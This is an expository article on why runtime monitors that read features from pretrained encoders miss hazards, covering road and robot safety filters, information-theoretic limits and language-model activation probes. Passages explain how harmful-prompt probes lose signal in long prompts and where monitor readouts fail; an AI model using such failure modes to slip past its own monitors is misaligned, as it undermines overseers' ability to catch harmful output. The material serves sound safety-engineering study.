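# How pretraining objectives limit what monitors built on foundation models can detect

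## Monitors that read features from a pretrained model

A runtime monitor watches a system while it works and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something goes wrong. Engineers add monitors to machine-learning systems because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and can report high confidence while they fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older safety engineering, where a monitor checks measurable quantities against rules written by experts. Such rules work for speed or altitude, but nobody can write a rule over a million pixel values that picks out fog. Engineers who build monitors for images, speech and text therefore first use a neural network to turn the raw input into a shorter list of numbers. They often use a network that was already trained for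 another purpose, such as matching pictures to captions or predicting the next word of a text. What the monitor can detect then depends on which differences between inputs that earlier training preserved.

A camera monitor on a car that drives itself part of the time has to detect fog thick enough to obscure the view, as well as kinds of obstacles that were absent from the driving software's training data. Dario and colleagues call a change such as fog a covariate shift (the scene looks different but contains the same things) and a change such as an unfamiliar obstacle a semantic shift (the scene contains something new).

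The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a detector that has the first half of this job. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone and includes a "degradation detection system" that is meant to recognise a poor view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis was that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise and how it identifies an obscured view. Because NHTSA still had to ask how the detector works, the case illustrates the job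 but is not evidence about pretrained networks.

### From camera frame to alarm

Call one camera frame x. The pretrained network, or encoder, f turns it into an embedding z = f(x), a list of numbers (768 of them in one common size of image encoder). The builder usually leaves the encoder frozen, which means that its weights stay exactly as pretraining left them. A scoring rule s then reduces the embedding to a single number, higher for more suspicious frames, and the monitor raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold t:

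alarm if s(f(x)) > t

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built road monitors of this kind. They ran the training images of the car's perception software through a frozen encoder and fitted a statistical model to the embeddings. The monitor scores each new frame by how well its embedding fits that model, and a few normal and abnormal frames are enough to set the alarm threshold. The response to an alarm is a separate design choice. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a framework for automated vehicles, the alarm switches the car from AI-based perception to a deterministic fallback without AI.

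Every stage after the pretrained model f receives only the embedding z, so the scoring rule has no access to the pixels. If fog changes the frame but barely changes z, a better threshold will not help the monitor detect it.

Builders accept that dependence mostly because labelled examples of danger are scarce. A builder may have some frames of thick fog but none of a rarer hazard, such as a mattress falling off a truck. Keser and colleagues point out that networks trained on small datasets typically fail to capture enough of a complex scene. A pretrained encoder has already processed a far larger and more varied collection, so the builder only has to fit the scoring rule, which can be very simple.

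Monitors also differ in how much computation they add. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that guarding one of Anthropic's language models with a separate, smaller model adds about 25% to the computation. A small classifier that reads numbers the guarded model already computes adds about 0.1%, though this figure is only illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential. This saving arises only when the monitored system supplies the features. The road monitor of Keser and colleagues runs a second network beside the driving software, so it saves training but not computation. However, it needs no access to the driving software's internals, which a manufacturer may well refuse to give.

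### Three kinds of monitor

If the builder has labelled examples of the thing to detect, the natural choice is to train a classifier. The simplest form is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, then adds up the results and an offset: s(z) = w·z + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that foggy frames score high and clear frames score low. Cunningham and colleagues use such probes to flag prompts that seek help with biological weapons. A probe trained only on fog labels does not learn to detect other things, such as mattresses.

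Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs no examples of the danger. The builder collects only normal inputs and flags whatever lies far from them. A crude distance score is the angle between a new frame's embedding and the mean of all the normal embeddings. Finer density scores estimate how densely the normal embeddings are packed around a given point and flag points where the density is low. A Gaussian mixture model can estimate this density by describing the distribution of normal embeddings as a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions. An alternative is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the normal embeddings to one standard bell-shaped distribution, where the density is easy to compute.

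OOD detection has its own weakness, since an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle an input unlike its training data perfectly well and fail on one that closely resembles that data. An OOD alarm is therefore sometimes poor evidence of a coming error.

Robots call for something more, because by the time a failure is visible it may be too late to prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of an arm that yanks an open bag of sweets upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, but no later movement can stop the spill. Their safety filter works inside a world model, a network that encodes observations and predicts how the encoding changes after an action. A classifier ℓ(z) gives each embedding a margin, negative if the embedding shows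 a failure. The filter then computes a value V that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action a. The formula takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value still reachable after the next action. Since V(z′) is defined the same way, the formula applies at every later step, and V is the lowest margin the robot will pass through even if it acts as well as it can. While V is positive, the robot carries out its planned action. When V falls below zero, the filter replaces that action with the one that keeps V highest, which on the car might be braking. The embedding has to do more for the filter than for a fog probe, because it must support predictions as well as judgements about the present.

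### What the encoders learned to do first

An encoder's pretraining objective is the quantity its developers optimised before anyone built a monitor on it. For images, the oldest common objective is predicting labels. People sort photographs into fixed categories, as in ImageNet, and the network learns to output the right category. Recognising differences within a category does not help it do this.

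Other objectives need no labels. In a joint-embedding objective, developers make two versions of each image using random changes called augmentations, such as cropping and recolouring, and train the network to give both versions nearly the same embedding. The training method must also keep embeddings varied across images, because otherwise a network could score perfectly by giving every image the same embedding. The encoder DINO is trained with this kind of objective.

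A reconstruction objective, by contrast, trains the network to rebuild an image from a version with parts masked or corrupted. Autoencoders similarly compress the whole image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. When the loss is computed over pixels, errors in the sky and the asphalt contribute to it along with errors in the pedestrian.

CLIP is an example of a model pretrained to match images to captions. Its developers trained one encoder for images and another for text on a large set of captioned images, so that each image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The captions serve as labels with a much richer vocabulary.

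World models learn to predict the encoding of the next observation from an action and the encoding of the current observation. Some also learn to reconstruct the image, which ties the encoding to what the camera recorded. Others learn only by comparing predicted encodings with actual ones.

Most speech encoders are trained by masked speech prediction or by transcription. In masked speech prediction, developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the network to predict them from the surrounding sound, often as a code for a type of sound rather than as a waveform. In transcription, they train the network to output the words spoken in a recording, using written transcripts that rarely include sounds such as a cough or a slammed door.

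Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The features that a monitor reads are the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make that prediction.

### Measuring a monitor

Papers on OOD detection often report two numbers, and both can be calculated from a small invented example. Suppose a monitor scores 20 clear frames and 5 foggy ones. The clear frames' scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the foggy frames' scores are 12.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30.

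AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous input scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. The example has 100 pairs of a foggy frame and a clear frame. The foggy frame scores higher in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 90 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones, so lower is better. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 clear frames, so it falls between 19 and 20. Two of the five foggy frames score below that and pass as clear. The FPR95 is therefore 0.40, which looks much worse than the AUROC of 0.90 for the same scores.

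In this convention "positive" means normal, so a false positive is a hazard that the monitor missed. Work on harmful prompts usually reverses the convention, so a false positive there is a harmless prompt that the monitor flagged. The 95% operating point is also not sensible for every product. With a camera that delivers 30 frames per second, the monitor would reject an average of 1.5 normal frames per second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge their classifiers over false-alarm rates from 10% down to 0.1%.

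### Four ways to lose a cue

A cue is a property of the input that the monitor needs to decide correctly. For the car, the cues are the fog and the obstacle. A cue can be lost at several points between the scene and the alarm, and the fix depends on where it is lost.

Sometimes a monitor misses a hazard because its sensor never recorded the relevant information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows temperature only indirectly, when the wax has visibly melted. With that camera alone, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera added in both training and use, it succeeded in every trial. A different encoder could not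 have supplied the temperature reading, because the colour image did not contain one.

In other cases the sensor recorded the cue but the encoder lost it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, such that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images. Yet a filter using the embedding from the world model's encoder, which was trained to predict the next state, distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs. A filter using a separate encoder, which received the same images but was trained on safety labels, decided correctly in 86% of the pairs. The images therefore contained the information, but the world model's encoder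 had dropped it or shrunk it to almost nothing.

The embedding may also retain a cue in a form that the readout (the scoring rule) cannot extract. Keser and colleagues scored road images with synthetic objects pasted into them. On the same encoder features, a simple similarity score reached an AUROC of about 0.6, while a normalizing flow reached 0.99. If they had tried only the similarity score, they might have blamed the encoder. This loss is the easiest to repair because the builder can replace the small readout and keep the large encoder.

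The last possibility is that variation in nuisances hides the cue. A nuisance is a property that varies between inputs but should not affect the decision, such as the angle of the sun or the colour of the houses along the road. A small obstacle alters a few hundred pixels, while a passing cloud alters all of them. Cunningham and colleagues found the same problem in text. One of their probes averaged the activations over a whole prompt, and in long prompts, where the dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of the total, the signal was "drowned by noise". That probe did worse than even the smallest separate classifier they tested. They then kept the same trained weights but scored each token separately, smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens and took the highest value. With this change, the probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded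 model.

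## Why a monitor cannot separate inputs its encoder merges

Suppose the encoder f maps a frame of a clear road, x₁, and a frame of the same road in fog, x₂, to the same embedding, so f(x₁) = f(x₂). The scoring rule s then gives both frames the same score, s(f(x₁)) = s(f(x₂)), and the monitor raises an alarm for both or for neither. This holds whether s is a linear probe or a huge network trained on millions of labelled frames, because no training can make s give two scores to one embedding.

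A fibre is the set of all inputs that share one embedding, and a monitor can give only one answer per fibre. Suppose a fibre contains 100 frames, 70 of them clear and 30 foggy. Raising the alarm on this fibre produces 70 false alarms, and staying silent misses 30 hazards. Choosing at random does not help, because a monitor that raises the alarm with probability p makes 70p + 30(1 − p) mistakes on average, which is never below 30.

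Merging inputs is harmless when the monitor should give the same answer for all of them, and some merging is unavoidable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while a common embedding size is 768. Neural networks compute continuous functions, and no continuous function can map so many freely varying numbers to so few without giving some inputs the same output. A good encoder for a fog monitor would merge frames that differ only in pixel noise and keep apart frames that differ in fog.

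The argument applies only to monitors whose sole input is a single embedding. A monitor that also has a second sensor, or that reads a sequence of embeddings at least one of which the fog changes, may still separate the two frames. The argument also assumes that the encoder merges the frames exactly, but in practice fog will usually shift the embedding a little. A linear probe's scores for the two frames then differ by w·(z₁ − z₂), so a tiny shift produces a clear difference only if the weights are large, and large weights also magnify irrelevant shifts in the same direction. The usable information, meaning what a given kind of readout can extract, may therefore be much less than what the embedding contains.

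### Information lost before the alarm

Information theory turns this all-or-nothing limit into a matter of degree. Let y be the label that the monitor should predict, such as "fog" or "clear". The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y before anyone looks at the input, measured in bits. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(y; z) is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces that uncertainty on average. It obeys the data processing inequality:

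I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

In words, the embedding cannot contain more information about the label than the input did. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, include a short proof. The encoder computes z from x alone, so anyone who already has x learns nothing further about y from z. It follows that

I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; x | z)

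where the last term is the information that x would still add for someone who knows z. This term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. The same reasoning applies to the next stage, so the score s(z) contains at most as much information about y as the embedding does.

The equation also separates the encoder's losses from the sensor's. The sensor's loss is H(y) − I(y; x), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the complete recording. The colour camera over the pan of wax had this kind of loss. The encoder's loss is I(y; x | z). A different encoder can recover this information from the same recording, as the separately trained encoder did for most of the paired maze scenes.

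Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for camera images. But if a builder finds another network that predicts the label from the same recordings, that shows the encoder lost the information. If every network tried so far fails, the sensor may not have captured the information, or the networks may have been too weak or trained on too few examples.

Federici and colleagues define a representation z of an input x as sufficient for a label y if z keeps all the information in x about y. Formally, I(x; y | z) = 0, or equivalently I(y; z) = I(y; x). The raw input is always sufficient because it has lost no information. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it contains only the information needed to predict y.

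In an invented world, four kinds of frame are equally common: a car in clear weather, a car in fog, a truck in clear weather and a truck in fog. Developers pretrain an encoder to name the vehicle. An embedding that records both vehicle and weather contains 2 bits, while one that records only the vehicle contains 1 bit. Both are sufficient to do the pretraining task perfectly, and the 1-bit embedding is also minimal. But it is identical for clear and foggy frames of the same vehicle, so a monitor that reads only this embedding cannot detect fog.

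### From bits to mistakes

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. For a label with two values it takes the form

H_b(e) ≥ H(y) − I(y; z)

where e is the share of wrong answers and H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Suppose half of all frames are foggy, so that H(y) = 1, and the embedding contains 0.2 bits about fog. Then H_b(e) must be at least 0.8, which requires an error rate of at least about 24%. No choice of scoring rule or amount of labelled data can bring it lower.

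The four-frame world shows how such a small amount of information can arise. Suppose half the frames are still foggy, but trucks make up three quarters of the vehicles in fog and one quarter in clear weather. The embedding that records only the vehicle now contains about 0.19 bits about the weather. The best monitor raises the alarm for every truck and is wrong 25% of the time, the minimum that Fano's inequality allows. Yet it cannot separate a truck in fog from a truck in clear weather, and it would stop working if the mix of traffic changed.

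Fano's inequality is much less informative for rare hazards. If only 1% of frames are hazardous, H(y) is about 0.08 bits. Even when the embedding contains no information about the hazard, the inequality implies only that the error rate is at least 1%. A monitor that always answers "safe" achieves this rate and misses every hazard. A monitor that catches 90% of hazards and raises false alarms on 5% of safe frames makes 10 misses and 495 false alarms in 10,000 frames. Its error rate is about 5%, five times that of the monitor that always answers "safe".

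The inequality is hard to use for a rare hazard because it bounds an error rate that counts misses and false alarms together. A builder can instead apply it to a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and safe frames, where the error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If the embedding contains 0.2 bits about the hazard on this set, that average is at least 24%.

### The label blindness theorem

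In the four-frame world the fog disappeared because the encoder was minimal and the task did not depend on weather. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove the general version. Their input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the pretraining task y₁ depends only on x₁. Among the encoders that are sufficient for the task, they consider those that minimise

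L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

This loss adds one for each bit the embedding keeps and subtracts β for each bit about the task. The theorem's conclusion is that I(x₂; z) = 0, so the embedding contains no information about any label that depends only on x₂. Yang and colleagues call this condition label blindness.

The proof rules out every embedding except those that depend on x₁ alone. All sufficient embeddings contain the same amount of information about the task, so they have the same credit term and differ only in I(x; z). For a deterministic encoder, I(x; z) is the entropy of the embedding. An embedding that depends on x₂ alone is not sufficient, because it contains no information about the task. One that depends on both parts must contain information about x₂ as well as the task, which makes its entropy higher than necessary.

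Yang and colleagues show that choosing the training images to suit the monitor's purpose does not avoid the problem. Suppose that x₁ is a person's identity, x₂ is the facial expression, and the builder trains only on happy and sad faces so that angry ones will count as anomalies. Because identity and expression are independent, selecting images by expression does not change the distribution of identities, and training still does not require the encoder to represent expressions. Angry faces then get the same distribution of embeddings as happy and sad ones.

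An older result by Federici and colleagues, the "no free generalization" theorem, does not need the assumption about the task. If a representation z′ contains less information about an input x than z does, there is always some label that z helps to predict and about which z′ contains no information. It follows that if an encoder discards any information about a discrete input, its output contains no information about at least one label that the input would predict.

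Federici and colleagues prove this by constructing a label y that is independent of z′ but, together with z′, determines x. Roughly speaking, y records which of the inputs sharing the same z′ was the actual one. In the four-frame world, where vehicles and weather are independent, y is the weather. For real photographs, y could equally be the exact pattern of noise on the camera chip, which no monitor needs. The theorem therefore rules out a compressed encoder that serves every conceivable monitor, but not one that keeps all the cues on a builder's list of hazards.

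Yang and colleagues conclude that no OOD detector trained without labels can work for all data. That is true in the same sense, but we can't infer from it whether such a detector works for fog or fallen mattresses.

### Holding out a dataset's own classes

To expose label blindness, Yang and colleagues also held out a random 25% of a dataset's classes as anomalies and treated the rest as normal. They call this adjacent OOD detection, and repeated each experiment three times with different classes held out. Benchmarks for OOD detection usually take the normal images from one dataset and the anomalies from another, so a monitor can succeed by using any difference between the datasets. Yang and colleagues argue that deployed systems will encounter adjacent anomalies. Their example is a dataset of diseases, which cannot include diseases that emerge after it is collected, even though a new disease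 may look much like an old one.

Yang and colleagues used photographs of seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. Their supervised monitor was a classifier trained on the remaining classes, and it treated an image as suspicious when its highest class probability was low. For the monitors without labels, they trained one encoder on the same images with SimCLR, a joint-embedding method, and another to predict how far an image had been rotated. Both of these monitors scored an image by the distance of its embedding from those of normal images. A diffusion monitor used a generative model to fill in masked squares of an image and compared the result with the original. They also tested CLIPN, a pretrained version of CLIP that receives the names of the normal classes as text.

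The table gives the AUROC that Yang and colleagues measured, with a range where they tried several scoring rules.

| Monitor | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR | 0.520–0.550 | 0.525–0.527 | 0.611–0.644 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.461–0.466 | 0.507–0.511 | 0.497–0.507 |
| Diffusion | 0.547–0.553 | 0.516–0.538 | 0.525–0.529 |
| CLIPN | 0.442–0.587 | 0.650–0.811 | 0.709–0.849 |

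On faces and cars, the monitors trained without labels did little better than guessing. The same SimCLR method was almost perfect at an easier task, reaching an AUROC of 0.997 when faces were the normal images and the general photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset were the anomalies. It also reached 0.776 on held-out classes of CIFAR-10 itself, where classes such as aeroplanes and dogs look very different from each other. SimCLR had therefore learned a lot about images in general and failed only on the finer distinctions.

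CLIPN fits the same explanation. Yang and colleagues found many captions in one of its pretraining datasets that give a car's make and model. Pictures captioned "angry" often contain no human face, and one shows a fist. With its best scoring rule, CLIPN beat the supervised classifier on cars and food, but it did not score above 0.587 on faces.

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not quite confirm it, because its independence assumption probably does not hold for SimCLR. A smile remains visible after cropping and recolouring, so information about expressions would help the encoder match two altered versions of a photograph, at least a little. A likelier explanation is that the encoder could match photographs well enough using easier features, such as head shape or lighting. Yang and colleagues show a heat map in which a SimCLR encoder responds only weakly to the regions around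 the eyebrows and mouth, which is consistent with both explanations. A poor distance score also does not prove that an embedding lacks the cue, as the road images with pasted-in objects showed.

The supervised monitor did better, but it still missed most of the held-out faces and cars. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it also accepted 88% of the faces and 89% of the cars. All the encoders except CLIPN's were small by current standards, used images of 64 by 64 pixels, and were trained only on the dataset that Yang and colleagues then tested them on. Monitors built on foundation models use encoders trained on far more varied images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them.

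### Do trained networks compress this far?

The theorem's other assumption, minimality, is very strong. A classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet has to output at most about 10 bits per image, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A minimal embedding would contain only those 10 bits, so all correctly classified photographs of one breed of dog would share a single embedding. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption with the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, according to which networks learn to discard information irrelevant to their task.

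The main evidence for that theory came from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who reported in 2017 that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, the hidden layers gain information about both the input and the correct output. In a longer compression phase, they lose information about the input.

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced this result with the original code, then made one change. They replaced the network's tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are far more common in practice. ReLUs output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With this change, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training.

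They attribute the compression to how researchers measure information. A deterministic network with continuous outputs generally preserves infinitely many bits about a continuous input, so researchers sort the outputs into bins to get a finite figure. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins between −1 and 1. As training increases the weights of a tanh network, most outputs move into the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls towards 1 bit per unit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and do not cluster this way. The measured compression therefore depends on the type of unit and the choice of bins. Because the bins are not part of the network, a monitor that reads the unbinned outputs may recover distinctions that the measurement ignores.

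Later work has not settled the matter. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists experiments that found compression, including one with a ReLU network on handwritten digits and one with ResNets, a common family of image networks, on ImageNet. But *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review that considers the absence of compression more likely, and work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen that finds compression consistently only in the output layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023), the review that Yang and colleagues cite for their loss function, calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

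Evidence from language models supports both sides. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went through both phases and approached the theoretical optimum, while smaller models struggled to compress. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that late layers still contain very rich information, and attributes this partly to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry information past the layer.

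Encoders also lose some information for reasons unrelated to the pretraining objective. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder can rebuild from that layer's output. In seven of the nine image classifiers it examined, the share of variance the decoder could rebuild fell from nearly 100% in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. How much a layer compresses its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Layers with random weights also lost information, and the effect of training varied by architecture. So when an encoder drops a cue, the pretraining objective may not be the cause.

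Saxe and colleagues studied networks whose input had one part that mattered for the task and another that did not. During training, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part even while their total information about the input increased. An encoder can therefore be far from minimal and still lose the cue a monitor needs. This makes the theorem's conclusion plausible as a tendency, but the builder has to measure how much of a particular cue survives in a particular encoder.

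### Larger encoders and more labels

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a small version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO that was trained on a large and varied collection of images. They used eleven datasets with narrow subjects, such as tissue samples, satellite images and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset and scored images by their distance from the nearest normal embeddings. Excluding one dataset they treated as an outlier, the frozen encoder reached an average AUROC of 0.651 on held-out classes, which is better than guessing but still poor. On images from entirely different domains, such as handwritten digits among tissue samples, it reached 0.996.

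They then fine-tuned the same encoder on the labels of the normal classes and applied the same distance score. The AUROC rose to 0.758 on held-out classes but fell to 0.910 on images from other domains. At the usual threshold, the monitor accepted 25.4% of the images from other domains, up from 0.9%. Fine-tuning had improved the encoder's separation of classes but weakened its separation of domains, which no label depended on because every training image came from the same domain.

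*Domain Feature Collapse* explains this with a theorem that mirrors the label blindness theorem, in which minimal embeddings discard all information about the domain. An AUROC of 0.910 suggests that the embeddings kept much, though not all, of that information. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly. By Fano's inequality, good detection shows that an embedding contains information about the domain, but poor detection does not show that the information is gone.

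In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the same weakness in supervised encoders with a simpler case. They trained a small classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on images of dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles do not separate cats from dogs, and a distance score separated dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

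To find out how much better any score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images, an advantage no real OOD monitor has, and tested it on new images of both kinds. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no method reading those features can remove. On a difficult benchmark that pairs ImageNet with similar images of unfamiliar classes, this error shrank only slowly as encoders grew, and it was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model.

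However, that figure is a limit only for linear readouts. Images that a flat boundary cannot separate may still have different embeddings, and a more flexible readout trained on enough examples could tell some of them apart.

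## Information that is present but hard for a monitor to read

A linear probe may fail to detect fog because the encoder discarded the information about fog or because it stored that information in a form the probe cannot use. The builder cannot tell which from the failure alone. A small invented embedding shows that a probe can entirely miss a cue that is fully present.

The embedding consists of two numbers, a and b. Each is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. A frame is foggy exactly when a and b differ, a rule called exclusive-or. Anyone who knows a and b can tell whether there is fog, so the embedding contains the full 1 bit about it. A linear probe computes

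s = w₁a + w₂b + c

The scores of the two foggy combinations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. So do the scores of the two clear combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Foggy and clear frames therefore have the same average score, so no threshold can completely separate them. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights.

Accuracy makes the result look better. A probe that raises the alarm whenever a + b is at least 1 is right for three of the four combinations, because it catches all the fog and gives a false alarm on half of the clear frames. The embedding contains all the information needed to detect fog, and one extra multiplication makes it readable, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 for every foggy frame and 0 for every clear one. But a builder who saw only the 75% accuracy might conclude that the embedding contains just a weak trace of fog.

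### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this difference. They start from a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f reads the embedding z and assigns a probability to every possible label y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit and a confident mistake costs much more. The lowest average penalty that the family can reach is

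H_V(y | z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y)

and the usable information is the amount by which access to z lowers that penalty:

I_V(z → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | z)

Here H_V(y) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in the family V can achieve without using z. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear probes on the exclusive-or embedding, usable information is zero. The best linear probe answers "50% fog" every time, because any weights that lower the penalty on some combinations of a and b raise it at least as much on the others. If the product ab is added as a third input, linear probes can use the full bit.

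Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a computer processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. An encoder similarly makes the information in an image easier for a monitor to use. The raw pixels contain everything the camera recorded about the fog, but a linear probe on them would detect the fog poorly.

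A builder could respond by choosing a more flexible readout, but that requires more labelled examples. Xu and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more complex families of readouts. For a rare hazard, the builder may have only a few dozen examples, so the relevant family is one small enough to train on them.

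### Do language models erase anything?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against the idea that models erase cues. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they prove that a standard language model almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token. They argue that when a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing".

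Their proof treats the activations as a function of the model's weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the chance of landing on a set with no volume is zero. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so the chance that the two prompts share a last-token state remains zero after any finite number of training steps.

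This is consistent with the earlier point that continuous functions must merge some images, because text comes in discrete tokens. A model with a limited vocabulary and context length can receive only finitely many prompts, which leaves room to give each one its own point. Digital images are also discrete, so a similar theorem might hold for image encoders, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the result depends on restricting the inputs to real text. If the inputs can be arbitrary numbers, it is possible to find different inputs with nearly the same output.

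Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and other sources, and compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs. No pair coincided in any layer of any of the six models. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

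Their algorithm SIPIT recovers the text. It starts with the first token, tries candidates from the vocabulary, and keeps the one that produces exactly the observed state. With that token fixed, it moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. However, SIPIT needs the states at every position in a layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for that case.

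### Why different embeddings can still be too close

If a monitor reads the last-token state at full precision, no two prompts share a state, so the argument about merged inputs does not apply. But the theorem guarantees only that the distance between two states is greater than zero. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart. For a linear probe to give these two prompts scores that differ by 1, its weight vector must have a length of at least 1,000, which magnifies noise just as much. In the last layer, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, so a length of about 1.6 could be enough. SIPIT is also sensitive to noise when states are close together, because the proof that it works on noisy states requires the noise to be less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

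A monitor also has a harder task than SIPIT. SIPIT can run the model on each candidate and compute the exact state it would produce, so it never has to generalise. A monitor has to label prompts that nobody has tried before. Having a different state for every prompt helps with this only if the states of dangerous prompts lie in a region that a small readout can learn from examples. Encrypted messages also differ from one another, but a linear classifier cannot sort them by topic.

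Some prompts produce states much closer together than those of the prompts in the collision search. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. It proves that their last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of token positions fades with distance. This happens because each state is built largely from weighted averages over the preceding tokens, and one extra copy of a token changes an average over thousands very little.

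They measured this in the language model Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string of ones and comparing its states for strings that differed by a single digit. At about 50 digits, the difference between the states was already close to the smallest that the number format can represent. The states converged more slowly with random digits. In a similar copying task, a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

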